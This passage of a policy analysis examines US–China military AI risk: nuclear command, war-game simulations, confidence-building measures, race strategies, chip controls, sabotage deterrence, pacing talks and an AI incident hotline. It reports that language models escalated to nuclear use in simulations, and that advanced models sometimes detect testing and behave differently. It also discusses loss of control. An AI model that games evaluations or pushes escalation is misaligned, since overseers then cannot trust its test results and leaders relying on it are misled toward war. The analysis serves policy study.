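The first pathway arises from a shift in power, so better safety engineering would not remove it. Stokes and colleagues, who write for American and allied policymakers, therefore recommend narrowly constraining China's military AI, keeping American capabilities at the cutting edge, and negotiating with Beijing to reduce risk. Some Chinese analysts make the same argument about the United States.

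### AI in nuclear command

Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could help US forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles, which would weaken its ability to strike back. The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) attributes this finding to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States has about 1,800 deployed and thousands more in storage. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences say AI could also speed up American nuclear decisions and leave rivals less time to react. Others worry that their own commanders would rely too heavily on automated assessments in a crisis.

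Such fears could make an accident harder to contain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a country is that it can strike back, the less likely it should be to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. By the same logic, if Beijing feared losing its missiles, it would have more reason to automate its warning systems and to act quickly after the shooting at the reef.

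AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the nuclear launch decision to a machine, now or in the future. It expects AI to raise the risk of nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed instead. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that intelligence and conventional systems outside launch control also shape what leaders believe, and that AI in those systems may give them false confidence. A president could keep full control of the launch decision and still base it on a report like the one about the Chinese ship.

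The Chinese missile in the incident adds another uncertainty, because some missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Nuclear and conventional forces may also share satellite links. Sun concludes that separating the two is often technically infeasible, so governments need better ways to judge in real time what a launch means.

### What simulations have found

Most of the published experiments test language models in the role of national leaders, so they are more relevant to the later stages of the incident than to the vessel. Euronews (2026) reported that chatbots in a preprint from King's College London almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. The peace network TRANSCEND gives figures for what appears to be the same study. Each model led a nuclear-armed country in a Cold War-style standoff and was not instructed to escalate or to win at all costs. Over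 21 games and 329 turns, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one game. None surrendered or made a meaningful concession.

Twenty-one games is a small sample for such striking numbers. To show that models are more aggressive than people, researchers would have to run the same games with human players. AI Frontiers makes the more basic criticism that governments will not let models make such decisions. The results matter more if leaders ask a model for options, because an aggressive model could bias their decision. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, cites research in which some models, including China's DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

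Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) reports that when Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution began running war games with AI models, she noticed that the models escalated but did not de-escalate.

Hoover also ran a game with human players that more closely resembled the incident at the reef. In the journalist's account *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an AI-enabled defensive system drives a crisis over Taiwan towards all-out war. American political staffers and China specialists played China's top commanders in a Washington conference room, so they could explore how such a crisis might feel but not how Chinese officers would behave.

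### Measures to break the chain

Horowitz and Scharre examine several confidence-building measures without endorsing any particular one. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, proposes others in his response to Sisson, as do Sun and Xiao.

| Measure | Proposed or examined by | What it could stop | How the other side could see compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards | Horowitz and Scharre; Kahl | The misreading of the ship | Poorly; it can read published procedures but not watch the tests |
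| Rules for encounters | Horowitz and Scharre | The shot | Well; it can watch how vessels behave |
| Markings on autonomous vessels | Horowitz and Scharre | The close approach, and some confusion afterwards | It can see the marking but not confirm that it is true |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Horowitz and Scharre | The meeting of the two vessels | It can see a vessel there, but not always whether a person controls it |
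| Human approval of any weapon use in peacetime encounters | Kahl | The shot | Hardly at all, unless the operator shares its records |
| Notice of exercises or deployments | Kahl; Sun | The false link between the shooting and the morning's flights | It can compare the notices with what it observes |
| Set procedures and authenticated messages after an unintended act | Kahl; Sun | The mistaking of failure for intent | It receives the messages, and can test the line in drills |
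| Joint or parallel crisis exercises | Xiao; Sun | The same mistake, and a hasty reply | Directly in a joint exercise; through reports in a parallel one |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Horowitz and Scharre | An automatic nuclear response | Poorly; crews on bombers and submarines are easier to check than launch procedures |
| No AI interference with nuclear command | Kahl | A false nuclear alarm or a cut connection | Only by detecting a breach |

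The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the model for rules at sea. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set out how ships should communicate their presence and movements, and established regular consultations. A version for autonomous systems could add advance notice of deployments in disputed areas and a military hotline. Such rules suit AI because rivals can see what a vessel does, even though they can't inspect its code.

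One possible rule would bar autonomous vessels from firing first. If every country adopted it, none would gain by breaking it unless it wanted a conflict. In the incident, the vessel would hold fire because the Chinese ship hadn't fired, even though the software classified it as an attacker. The rule would fail if the software classified a flash of sunlight as gunfire. Kahl's requirement of human approval would also cover that case, but compliance would be much harder for outsiders to check, and a vessel without a radio link couldn't fire even in self-defence.

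The United States and China have signed similar agreements for crewed forces, on maritime consultation in 1998 and on air and sea encounters in 2014, yet incidents continued. India and China have a slightly more encouraging record. Their border agreements did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but soldiers mostly avoided using firearms, as the agreements required. Rules also fail when breaking them brings a large advantage. During the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so navies abandoned them. There has been some Chinese interest in a new agreement. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, recommended confidence-building measures covering military AI and cited the 1972 agreement.

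Paint, lights, flags or a radio signal could be used to show a coast guard crew that it is dealing with a machine. Such markings would help only if navies had good reason to mark their vessels truthfully. Horowitz and Scharre warn that even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems would do, so a foreign crew could easily trust a marking and misread it. Kahl points out that platforms that use AI look much like those that don't. This also weakens the case for closed areas, since a vessel under remote control may look exactly like one that steers itself. Closed areas are most needed where governments disagree about ownership, but staying out of those places could look like giving up a claim.

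A drawback of testing standards is that, if they worked, they would make a rival's weapons more reliable. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether an adversary's AI is more dangerous when it is effective or when it is prone to accidents. In the reef incident, at least, both countries would be better off if the vessel could recognise a coast guard ship. Countries could reduce the drawback by sharing general procedures and keeping technical details secret.

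Keeping humans in control of nuclear use looks like the easiest promise to make. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do the other side little harm, because most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control. Some might refuse, since a government that feared an attack on its leaders could want a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one. Horowitz and Scharre also consider a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and aircraft, which would not cover missiles. Breaking Defense (2025) suggests extending the 2024 pledge by the American and Chinese leaders to other nuclear powers and working out how to verify it.

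Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that unofficial talks between the United States and China have not produced an agreed glossary, and that the Chinese idea of "meaningful human control" has no counterpart in American terminology. CNAS wrote in 2022 that China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons covered only those that both kill indiscriminately and cannot be recalled. Such a ban would probably not cover the vessel at the reef, because it selected a target, even though it did so badly. Retired Chinese officers regarded the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as a way to avoid negotiations.

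Few people have worked on the details of these measures. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study an autonomous incidents agreement and related measures. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at a workshop that followed guessed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building for autonomous systems than everyone combined had spent before.

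### Could AI prevent more mistakes than it causes?

Armed forces make terrible mistakes without AI. In late February 2026, an American missile strike hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts that investigators traced the strike to an analyst's overlooked note and to computer systems that did not share information. Better AI might have found the note, but the US military's reported use of AI to select targets on a large scale in that war did not prevent the strike. Horowitz and Scharre also allow that AI could give governments a clearer view of each other's strength, which might prevent some wars that begin with miscalculation.

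Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council objected in November 2026 that concrete scenarios in which an AI failure causes a war are still scarce. The reef scenario partly meets his objection, but it also supports it, because several things must go wrong in a row. If five separate steps each had an even chance of happening, the whole chain would follow about one encounter in 32. If each step had a one in ten chance, it would follow one in 100,000. This calculation is too simple, because a tense week could make every step more likely at once. Sisson says that no widely accepted method exists for estimating the probability of such a crisis, and Sun attributes this to a lack of data about real military failures.

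Past failures suggest that safeguards greatly affect how far damage spreads. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. After the second such case, the US military effectively stopped using the system for the rest of the invasion, according to a CNAS commentary (2026). The commentary also compares two cyber weapons that spread beyond their targets. Stuxnet reached computers in 150 countries, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage.

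Governments can decide which dangers to address first without estimating how likely each one is. Sisson suggests ranking them by the number of foreseeable scenarios or by how close a technology is to military use. Sun would start with technologies that are nearly ready while watching for newer ones that may suddenly catch up. On that basis, encounters between uncrewed vessels or aircraft deserve early attention, because armed forces already send drones into disputed areas. The use of chatbots in intelligence work also deserves early attention, and rules for ships would not cover it.

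## Is there a race, and is it safer to win it, deter it or slow it?

Rules for ships and stricter checks on chatbots would make particular accidents less likely without easing the competition behind them. Analysts disagree about whether to call that competition a race, and about whether an American lead, more speed, threats of sabotage or a joint slowdown would make it safer.

### An arms race, or something else?

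Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses a 1979 definition by the conflict scholar Michael Wallace, who called a rivalry an arms race only if it made two countries' military spending grow abnormally fast. Such spending had historically grown by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that sum in one year would have increased its total budget by less than 1%.

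Private companies do most of the investing, and their spending has grown much faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that investment in training AI models has doubled every year for nearly a decade. But most private investment in AI does not go into weapons, so it doesn't make the rivalry an arms race in Wallace's sense. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, involving numerous countries and some violent groups, rather than one contest between the United States and China.

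Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", meaning that one country's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. During the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both armies ended up with a weapon that made soldiers suffer more and gave neither side much advantage. Military AI could follow the same course. Armed forces that expect a rival to automate may automate too, even if the machines make worse decisions, and may cut testing to avoid being second. This can happen without unusual growth in spending. Scharre therefore advised governments to invest visibly in testing and to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, because the claim gives others a reason to take shortcuts.

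In their Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the word "race". They argue that AI competition, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, because the country that is behind can keep improving its systems after the other has pulled ahead. A lead would become permanent only if the leading country used it to conquer or cripple its rival, or to threaten it with annihilation. If politicians who talk about winning mean this, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so openly.

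They also argue that knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The leader may therefore speed up its competitors by moving faster.

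Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips require expensive factories and skills that are hard to write down. The more important exception for AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months could grow into one that nobody can close, and "race" would be a fair description.

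### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of both race talk and an actual race. They worried that developers might neglect safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. Arbel and Tokson explain how talk of a race could start one. One government calls AI a race and invests accordingly, the other takes the investment as a sign of aggression and responds, and the response seems to prove the first government right.

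If race talk is creating the danger, much of that talk should come before any Chinese attempt to win, and there is some evidence that it did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observed that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies were giving away many leading models. One would not expect this in a race for a decisive weapon. Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded that American actors had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. For example, an official US commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024.

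But these observations provide little evidence about secret programmes, and the situation can change quickly. By September 2026 the Center for American Progress was describing two overlapping races, one among companies in each country and one between Washington and Beijing, with both governments pouring resources into AI. Nobody has measured how much American rhetoric contributed to this. Beijing may watch American chip controls and data centres more closely than speeches.

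Accident risk depends more on the pressure developers feel than on whether the competition is called a race. A company that fears a competitor may cut its testing whether or not anyone can win in the end. The dispute over whether there is a race matters more for strategy, because there is little point in taking great risks to win if nobody can.

### Win a lead and spend it on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in June 2024 that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses his main safety argument, that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it. If American developers were a year ahead, they could stop for six months to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and still be in front. Washington could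 then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The formal race models give this argument some support, since in several of them a leader with a close and hostile rival can't be careful without risking its lead.

A country that leads in AI also has a reason to use its lead to stop development late rather than early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that safety researchers may learn most from very capable systems, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. Powerful AI could also do some of the safety research. A country that stopped too soon might therefore use up its lead on research that doesn't apply to more capable systems.

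Companies have a mixed record of using a lead to work on safety. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, recalls that AI companies used to hold back some finished models for many months. By 2025, outside testing typically lasted between a few days and a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to better safety procedures and partly to tighter competition, which suggests that companies did use their leads for safety when they had larger ones. But OpenAI, which promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to aligning superintelligent AI, disbanded the team responsible the next year and, according to a press report, never kept the promise.

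The training pauses and delayed releases of 2026 used up a little of the American lead, but nobody has yet given up months of it to prepare for problems that have not appeared. Officials do not seem eager to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The main objection is that the lead may disappear before anyone can use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security for AI companies, on which only the highest level would stop a determined attempt by a well-resourced state. Experts generally put the companies at level two or three. A Chinese spy who copied an American model during a six-month pause could wipe out the lead that was supposed to make the pause possible. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack before the United States reached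 superintelligence. They also warn that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home.

Supporters of this strategy can reply that these are reasons to guard the lead better. Companies could improve their security, though probably not to the highest levels within a few months. Governments could also control chips, which are harder to copy than knowledge.

### Chip controls as a safety measure

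The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The safety argument for the restrictions is that frontier models need enormous numbers of these chips, so a country with fewer of them will progress more slowly, giving its rival more time for safety work. The restrictions would also limit the use of stolen models, since thieves who copy a model in an afternoon still need data centres to run it. Brundage expects other states to be close behind the United States, and to be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI.

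Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to track the most advanced ones through shipment records, inventories and features that report a chip's location. Their main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, a goal the United States and China could share. Using chip controls to hold China back is a separate aim, which Beijing has good reason to resist.

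Controls may also push Chinese companies to improve their algorithms, which controls can't block. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 moved the contest from computing power towards better algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could compete, and that scarce computing power made those laboratories more efficient. As algorithms improve, each chip does more. Rendall and colleagues expect developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so controls would delay but not prevent it.

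The delay makes accidents less likely only if somebody uses the time to improve safety. If American companies spend the extra months building faster, they gain no safety. Chinese laboratories with fewer chips may save them for training and cut their testing. Several participants in discussions around the 2026 World AI Conference complained that this was already happening. The policy has also been inconsistent. Washington has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which suggests to Rendall and colleagues that even the US government does not always behave as though it were in a race. The controls have a plausible safety rationale, but no one has yet shown that they have led to more safety work in either country.

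### Speed up to end the uncertainty

Sarah Kreps makes a very different case for speed. She wants to shorten the uncertain period before AGI, not to make the United States dominant. Her chapter appears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned to bring opposing views together.

AI progress is harder for governments to track than missile numbers because it is hidden in data, code and private computers. Kreps compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If each year of uncertainty carried a 2% chance of a disastrous misjudgement (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 45% over 30 years and 26% over 15. Shortening the wait would therefore greatly reduce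 the total risk if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if haste doubled the yearly risk to 4%, the total over 15 years would be about 46%, roughly the same as over 30 years at 2%.

Kreps also expects AGI to be useful once it arrives. Leaders could use it to simulate a crisis, for example to estimate how a blockade would affect an opponent's politics or how likely it was to lead to war. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on common assumptions and formats, so that rivals would at least see similar forecasts. She concedes that leaders might trust such forecasts too much, and that an AI system's errors could build up over several decisions. In response, she proposes that armed forces test the systems early and agree on procedures for handling mistakes.

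The main objection to acceleration, made in Brundage's chapter, is that AI is hard to make safe and speed leaves less time to do it. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do so. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and further acceleration would shorten it very little while leaving less time for testing.

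Kreps would accelerate AI development only with "structured transparency". She proposes that governments track computing power, audit hardware and look for the electricity use of large training runs. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out, and that China might prefer secrecy. Published test results may also mislead. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often detect testing and sometimes behave differently when they do. Kreps's argument supports openness more strongly than speed, because governments could adopt the monitoring she suggests without building anything faster.

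### Threaten to sabotage a dash for dominance

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, want governments to deter anyone from racing to superintelligence. They call their strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither superpower dared attack because the other would have destroyed it in return.

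If China learned that the United States was building superintelligence, it would have a reason to stop the project. The Americans might lose control of the system, which could harm China along with everybody else, or they might keep control and be able to dominate China. Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Each government could begin by secretly degrading the other's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If both expect this, neither should try to build superintelligence alone.

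Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see some of what happens inside them. They also want countries to keep competing in other ways, for instance by making their own chips. MAIM is attractive as a way to prevent accidents because it addresses loss of control without requiring either government to trust the other's promises or sign a treaty.

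The comparison with MAD is imperfect because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an obvious attack. A government using MAIM would have to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival's computers were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't act, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The episode shows that governments consider preventive attacks but can be reluctant to carry them out.

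Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a commentary by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr on why MAIM may be unstable. Mueller also contributed a chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues on how to prevent attacks on AI projects. He stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could attack because it wrongly thought a rival was about to succeed. He also notes that the victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to blame, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Among other defences, he discusses hardening and hiding AI facilities. This is sensible for a country that fears an attack, but it conflicts with MAIM, which depends on both countries' projects staying visible and vulnerable.

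James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that governments would need to attack. He argues that even AGI could not reliably find and destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, because the opponent could use decoys, move its weapons around and disconnect its systems from networks. He adds that no one could test such a strike in advance. If he is right, a country that lost the race would still be safe from invasion, and much of the motive for sabotage would disappear. The country would still have reason to fear an accident, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control could do great damage without disarming anyone.

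Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what would happen if sabotage stopped working. They argue that hackers have caused surprisingly little severe damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, and that a large AI project could use its own AI to find and fix its weaknesses. If covert methods failed, a government would have only missiles left, and it might fire at a data centre because it mistakenly believed that a rival was training a dangerous model there. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they accept that a government might take the risk if it saw clear signs of runaway progress, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

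MAIM could also make it harder to tell accidents from attacks. If governments expected sabotage, they might blame a rival for an ordinary fault in a training run. A saboteur who damaged a model without stopping its training could also cause the kind of unpredictable behaviour that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that an unrestrained race is dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this and say they can't tell whether deterrence or racing carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. They expect deterrence to work for a limited time at best, because developers will eventually be able to train advanced models without huge data centres that are easy to target. But they think deterrence deserves serious consideration if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive victory is close.

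### Slow down together

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin their case for a joint slowdown by accepting what supporters of racing believe: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate the world, it matters a great deal who that is, and others are racing or soon will be. They express this view in numbers, which they change as they add their own arguments. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of two countries.

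| Outcome for the country | Supporters of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. In the last column, racing alone is no better than holding back together, so a country certain of its rival's restraint loses nothing by holding back. But holding back while the rival races is still worse than racing too, so with these numbers even a small doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. If cooperation raised the value of joint restraint from 3 to 4, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution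 that only the order of the numbers matters, so this threshold is just an illustration. They also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, which the table leaves out.

Their reasons for putting a lower value on a race largely concern time. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Safety tests also lose most of their value when a developer that finds a danger can't stop without falling behind. Better alignment would not prevent every disaster. A group could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power, for example, or a government could start a war to stop a rival from getting such AI. Laws and agreements against these dangers take time to negotiate, however quickly the technology develops.

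Rendall and colleagues summarise the case against racing as three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might provoke a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They regard loss of control as the worst but don't claim it is certain. They quote a 2023 review which found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

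The usual objection is that China would cheat, or that the United States could not tell whether it had. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that governments would accept the monitoring a moratorium would require, and point out that the least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. They therefore put more hope in joint safety research, which could help even if attempts to limit AI failed. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that ordinary arms control suits AI poorly because military and civilian systems are often almost identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for making military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Companies that joined could keep access to profitable markets. The standards would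 help governments identify military systems but would not slow AI development.

### The proposal to discuss pacing

In September 2026 the Center for American Progress proposed that Washington and Beijing start by talking about pacing, or limiting the speed of AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not say how pacing would work. The think tank suggested opening the official talks planned for that month with an American briefing on the Hugging Face attack, followed by questions from the Chinese side. It then listed five things that the two governments could try to deliver:

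1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require steps towards pacing, narrow at first and with room to expand.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting, that could include officials, scientists, companies and independent safety groups.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should openly publish their latest research on alignment and on keeping AI under control.
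5. A joint statement by Presidents Trump and Xi expressing concern about loss of control and committing both governments to further talks.

The Center for American Progress bases its proposal on self-interest rather than trust. It argues that an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that Beijing probably thinks a rushed American company is the most likely source of one. China also showed signs of interest before the talks, when a post by its state broadcaster proposed separating genuine security threats from mere technological competition. The proposal's second item takes its wording from that post. The post also insisted that Washington investigate its own companies and have outsiders audit them before asking China for limits. The think tank replied that much of this was already under way, since several US states were investigating OpenAI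 and an Illinois law would require independent audits from January 2028.

Critics say that China would not negotiate in good faith, that nobody could monitor or enforce an agreement, and that slowing down would weaken the United States against its most serious rival. The Center for American Progress answers that talking carries little risk and that neither side has to agree to a pause. That is a good answer to people who oppose the talks, but not to those who doubt that pacing could work, because the five items contain no speed limit, no way to measure speed and no penalty for breaking an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who want binding rules, find few concrete proposals for enforcing them and mention economic sanctions as a starting point.

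The fourth item depends least on China. The Center for American Progress argues that safety research gives no lasting competitive advantage, and that publishing it could make Chinese models safer even if Beijing published nothing in return. This may be too optimistic, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product or weapon. The second item could be the hardest, because Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses, and a government that wanted to avoid limits could argue about the definition for years.

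### What each strategy takes for granted

The strategies partly overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with competition, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum keep deterrence as a fallback, and Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having as long as it doesn't become an excuse to abandon ordinary regulation. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about three factual questions.

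| Strategy | Size of the US lead | Chance of loss of control | Can a rival's restraint be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a lead and spend it on safety (Aschenbrenner) | At least several months, and safe from theft | Serious, but extra work near the end can reduce it enough | Not necessary at first; the leader would later set the terms |
| Speed up to end the uncertainty (Kreps) | Matters less than whether each side can see the other's progress | Manageable, and less worrying than misjudgement between governments | Partly, through test results, computing power and electricity use |
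| Deter by threatening sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not so large that a rival would notice or act too late | High enough for one country's project to endanger all | Yes, through spying and some openness about data centres |
| Slow down together (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum; Rendall and colleagues) | Uncertain or temporary, so slowing down gives up less | High enough to outweigh the benefits of being first | Well enough for binding limits; unnecessary for sharing safety research |
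| Begin by discussing pacing (Center for American Progress) | Not decisive, since talks require no pause | High enough to justify preparing limits now | Not yet; the talks would prepare the ground |

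## How would a US–China channel for AI incidents work?

The Center for American Progress put an "AI red phone" first on its list. A hotline wouldn't slow either country down, so both people who want America to win the competition and people who want a pause can support it. The United States and China agreed in principle in September 2026 to set up an incident channel. For it to work, they would have to agree on who answers and which incidents count, and China would need a reason to respond on this line when it has ignored others.

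### Why not use the lines that exist?

The US and China already have an emergency line between their presidents (since 1998), one between their armed forces (the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008) and one for cybercrime (since 2016). *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, 2026), a preview of research at IAPS, argues that the presidential and military lines suit AI badly. A call on the Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice. The people at either end have no special knowledge of AI, so they could repeat what an engineer told them but not judge how serious it was. The two governments also lack a shared definition of an AI incident and a procedure for handling one.

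Chinese officials have often refused to talk when it mattered, as Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, recount.

| Year | Event | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
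| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reaches his Chinese counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and the US defence secretary cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US Air Force shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the defence secretary's call |

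Elmgren and Koh say the 1999 and 2001 calls were made on the presidential line and went unanswered. Freeman and McFarland say Beijing did eventually respond, and that the ambassador made the 2001 call. But even 12 hours would be a long wait while an AI agent spread through computer networks.

Part of the explanation is how China makes decisions. Fortune (2023) reported that its system relies on slow consultation among political leaders and has no place for rival generals talking in real time. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who spoke directly to a foreign government could face charges of foreign influence, so nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days.

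Chinese leaders also distrust the purpose of hotlines. They suspect that Washington wants to use them to avoid the consequences of its own provocations. They see a hotline as a seatbelt for a speeding driver, because it makes American patrols near China feel safer to the Americans who order them. The exception in 2020 suggests that Beijing will take a call when it fears an imminent attack and wants to know what Washington intends. That is mildly encouraging for AI, since Beijing would also want to know Washington's intentions if an accident looked like the start of an attack.

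Nobody can say with much confidence how well hotlines work in general. *Call me maybe*, a Founders Pledge study, found little empirical evidence and high uncertainty. Governments keep most crisis messages secret, and researchers can't rerun a crisis without the hotline.

### The IAPS designs

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property. The event must also be grave enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The term is broader than "AI accident" because it includes misuse and the theft of a model by criminals. It excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

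They propose seven principles for the channel:

- It should be bilateral, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
- It should carry only technical information about incidents, and officials should use it regularly between emergencies.
- It should be voluntary and impose no enforceable duties.
- It should cover dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Attacks by one state on the other belong elsewhere.
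- Both governments should recognise it formally, fund it and provide for its renewal.
- Civilian agencies should run it, because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first.
- The two sides should be able to widen it later.

The fourth principle is hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, when the victim may not know whether a state is behind it. For this reason, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) left intent out of their own criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They point out that the World Health Organization's rules on reporting outbreaks cover both natural and deliberate ones. The sender usually knows more about intent than the receiver, so the principle may work better for helping senders decide what to report than for helping receivers decide what to believe.

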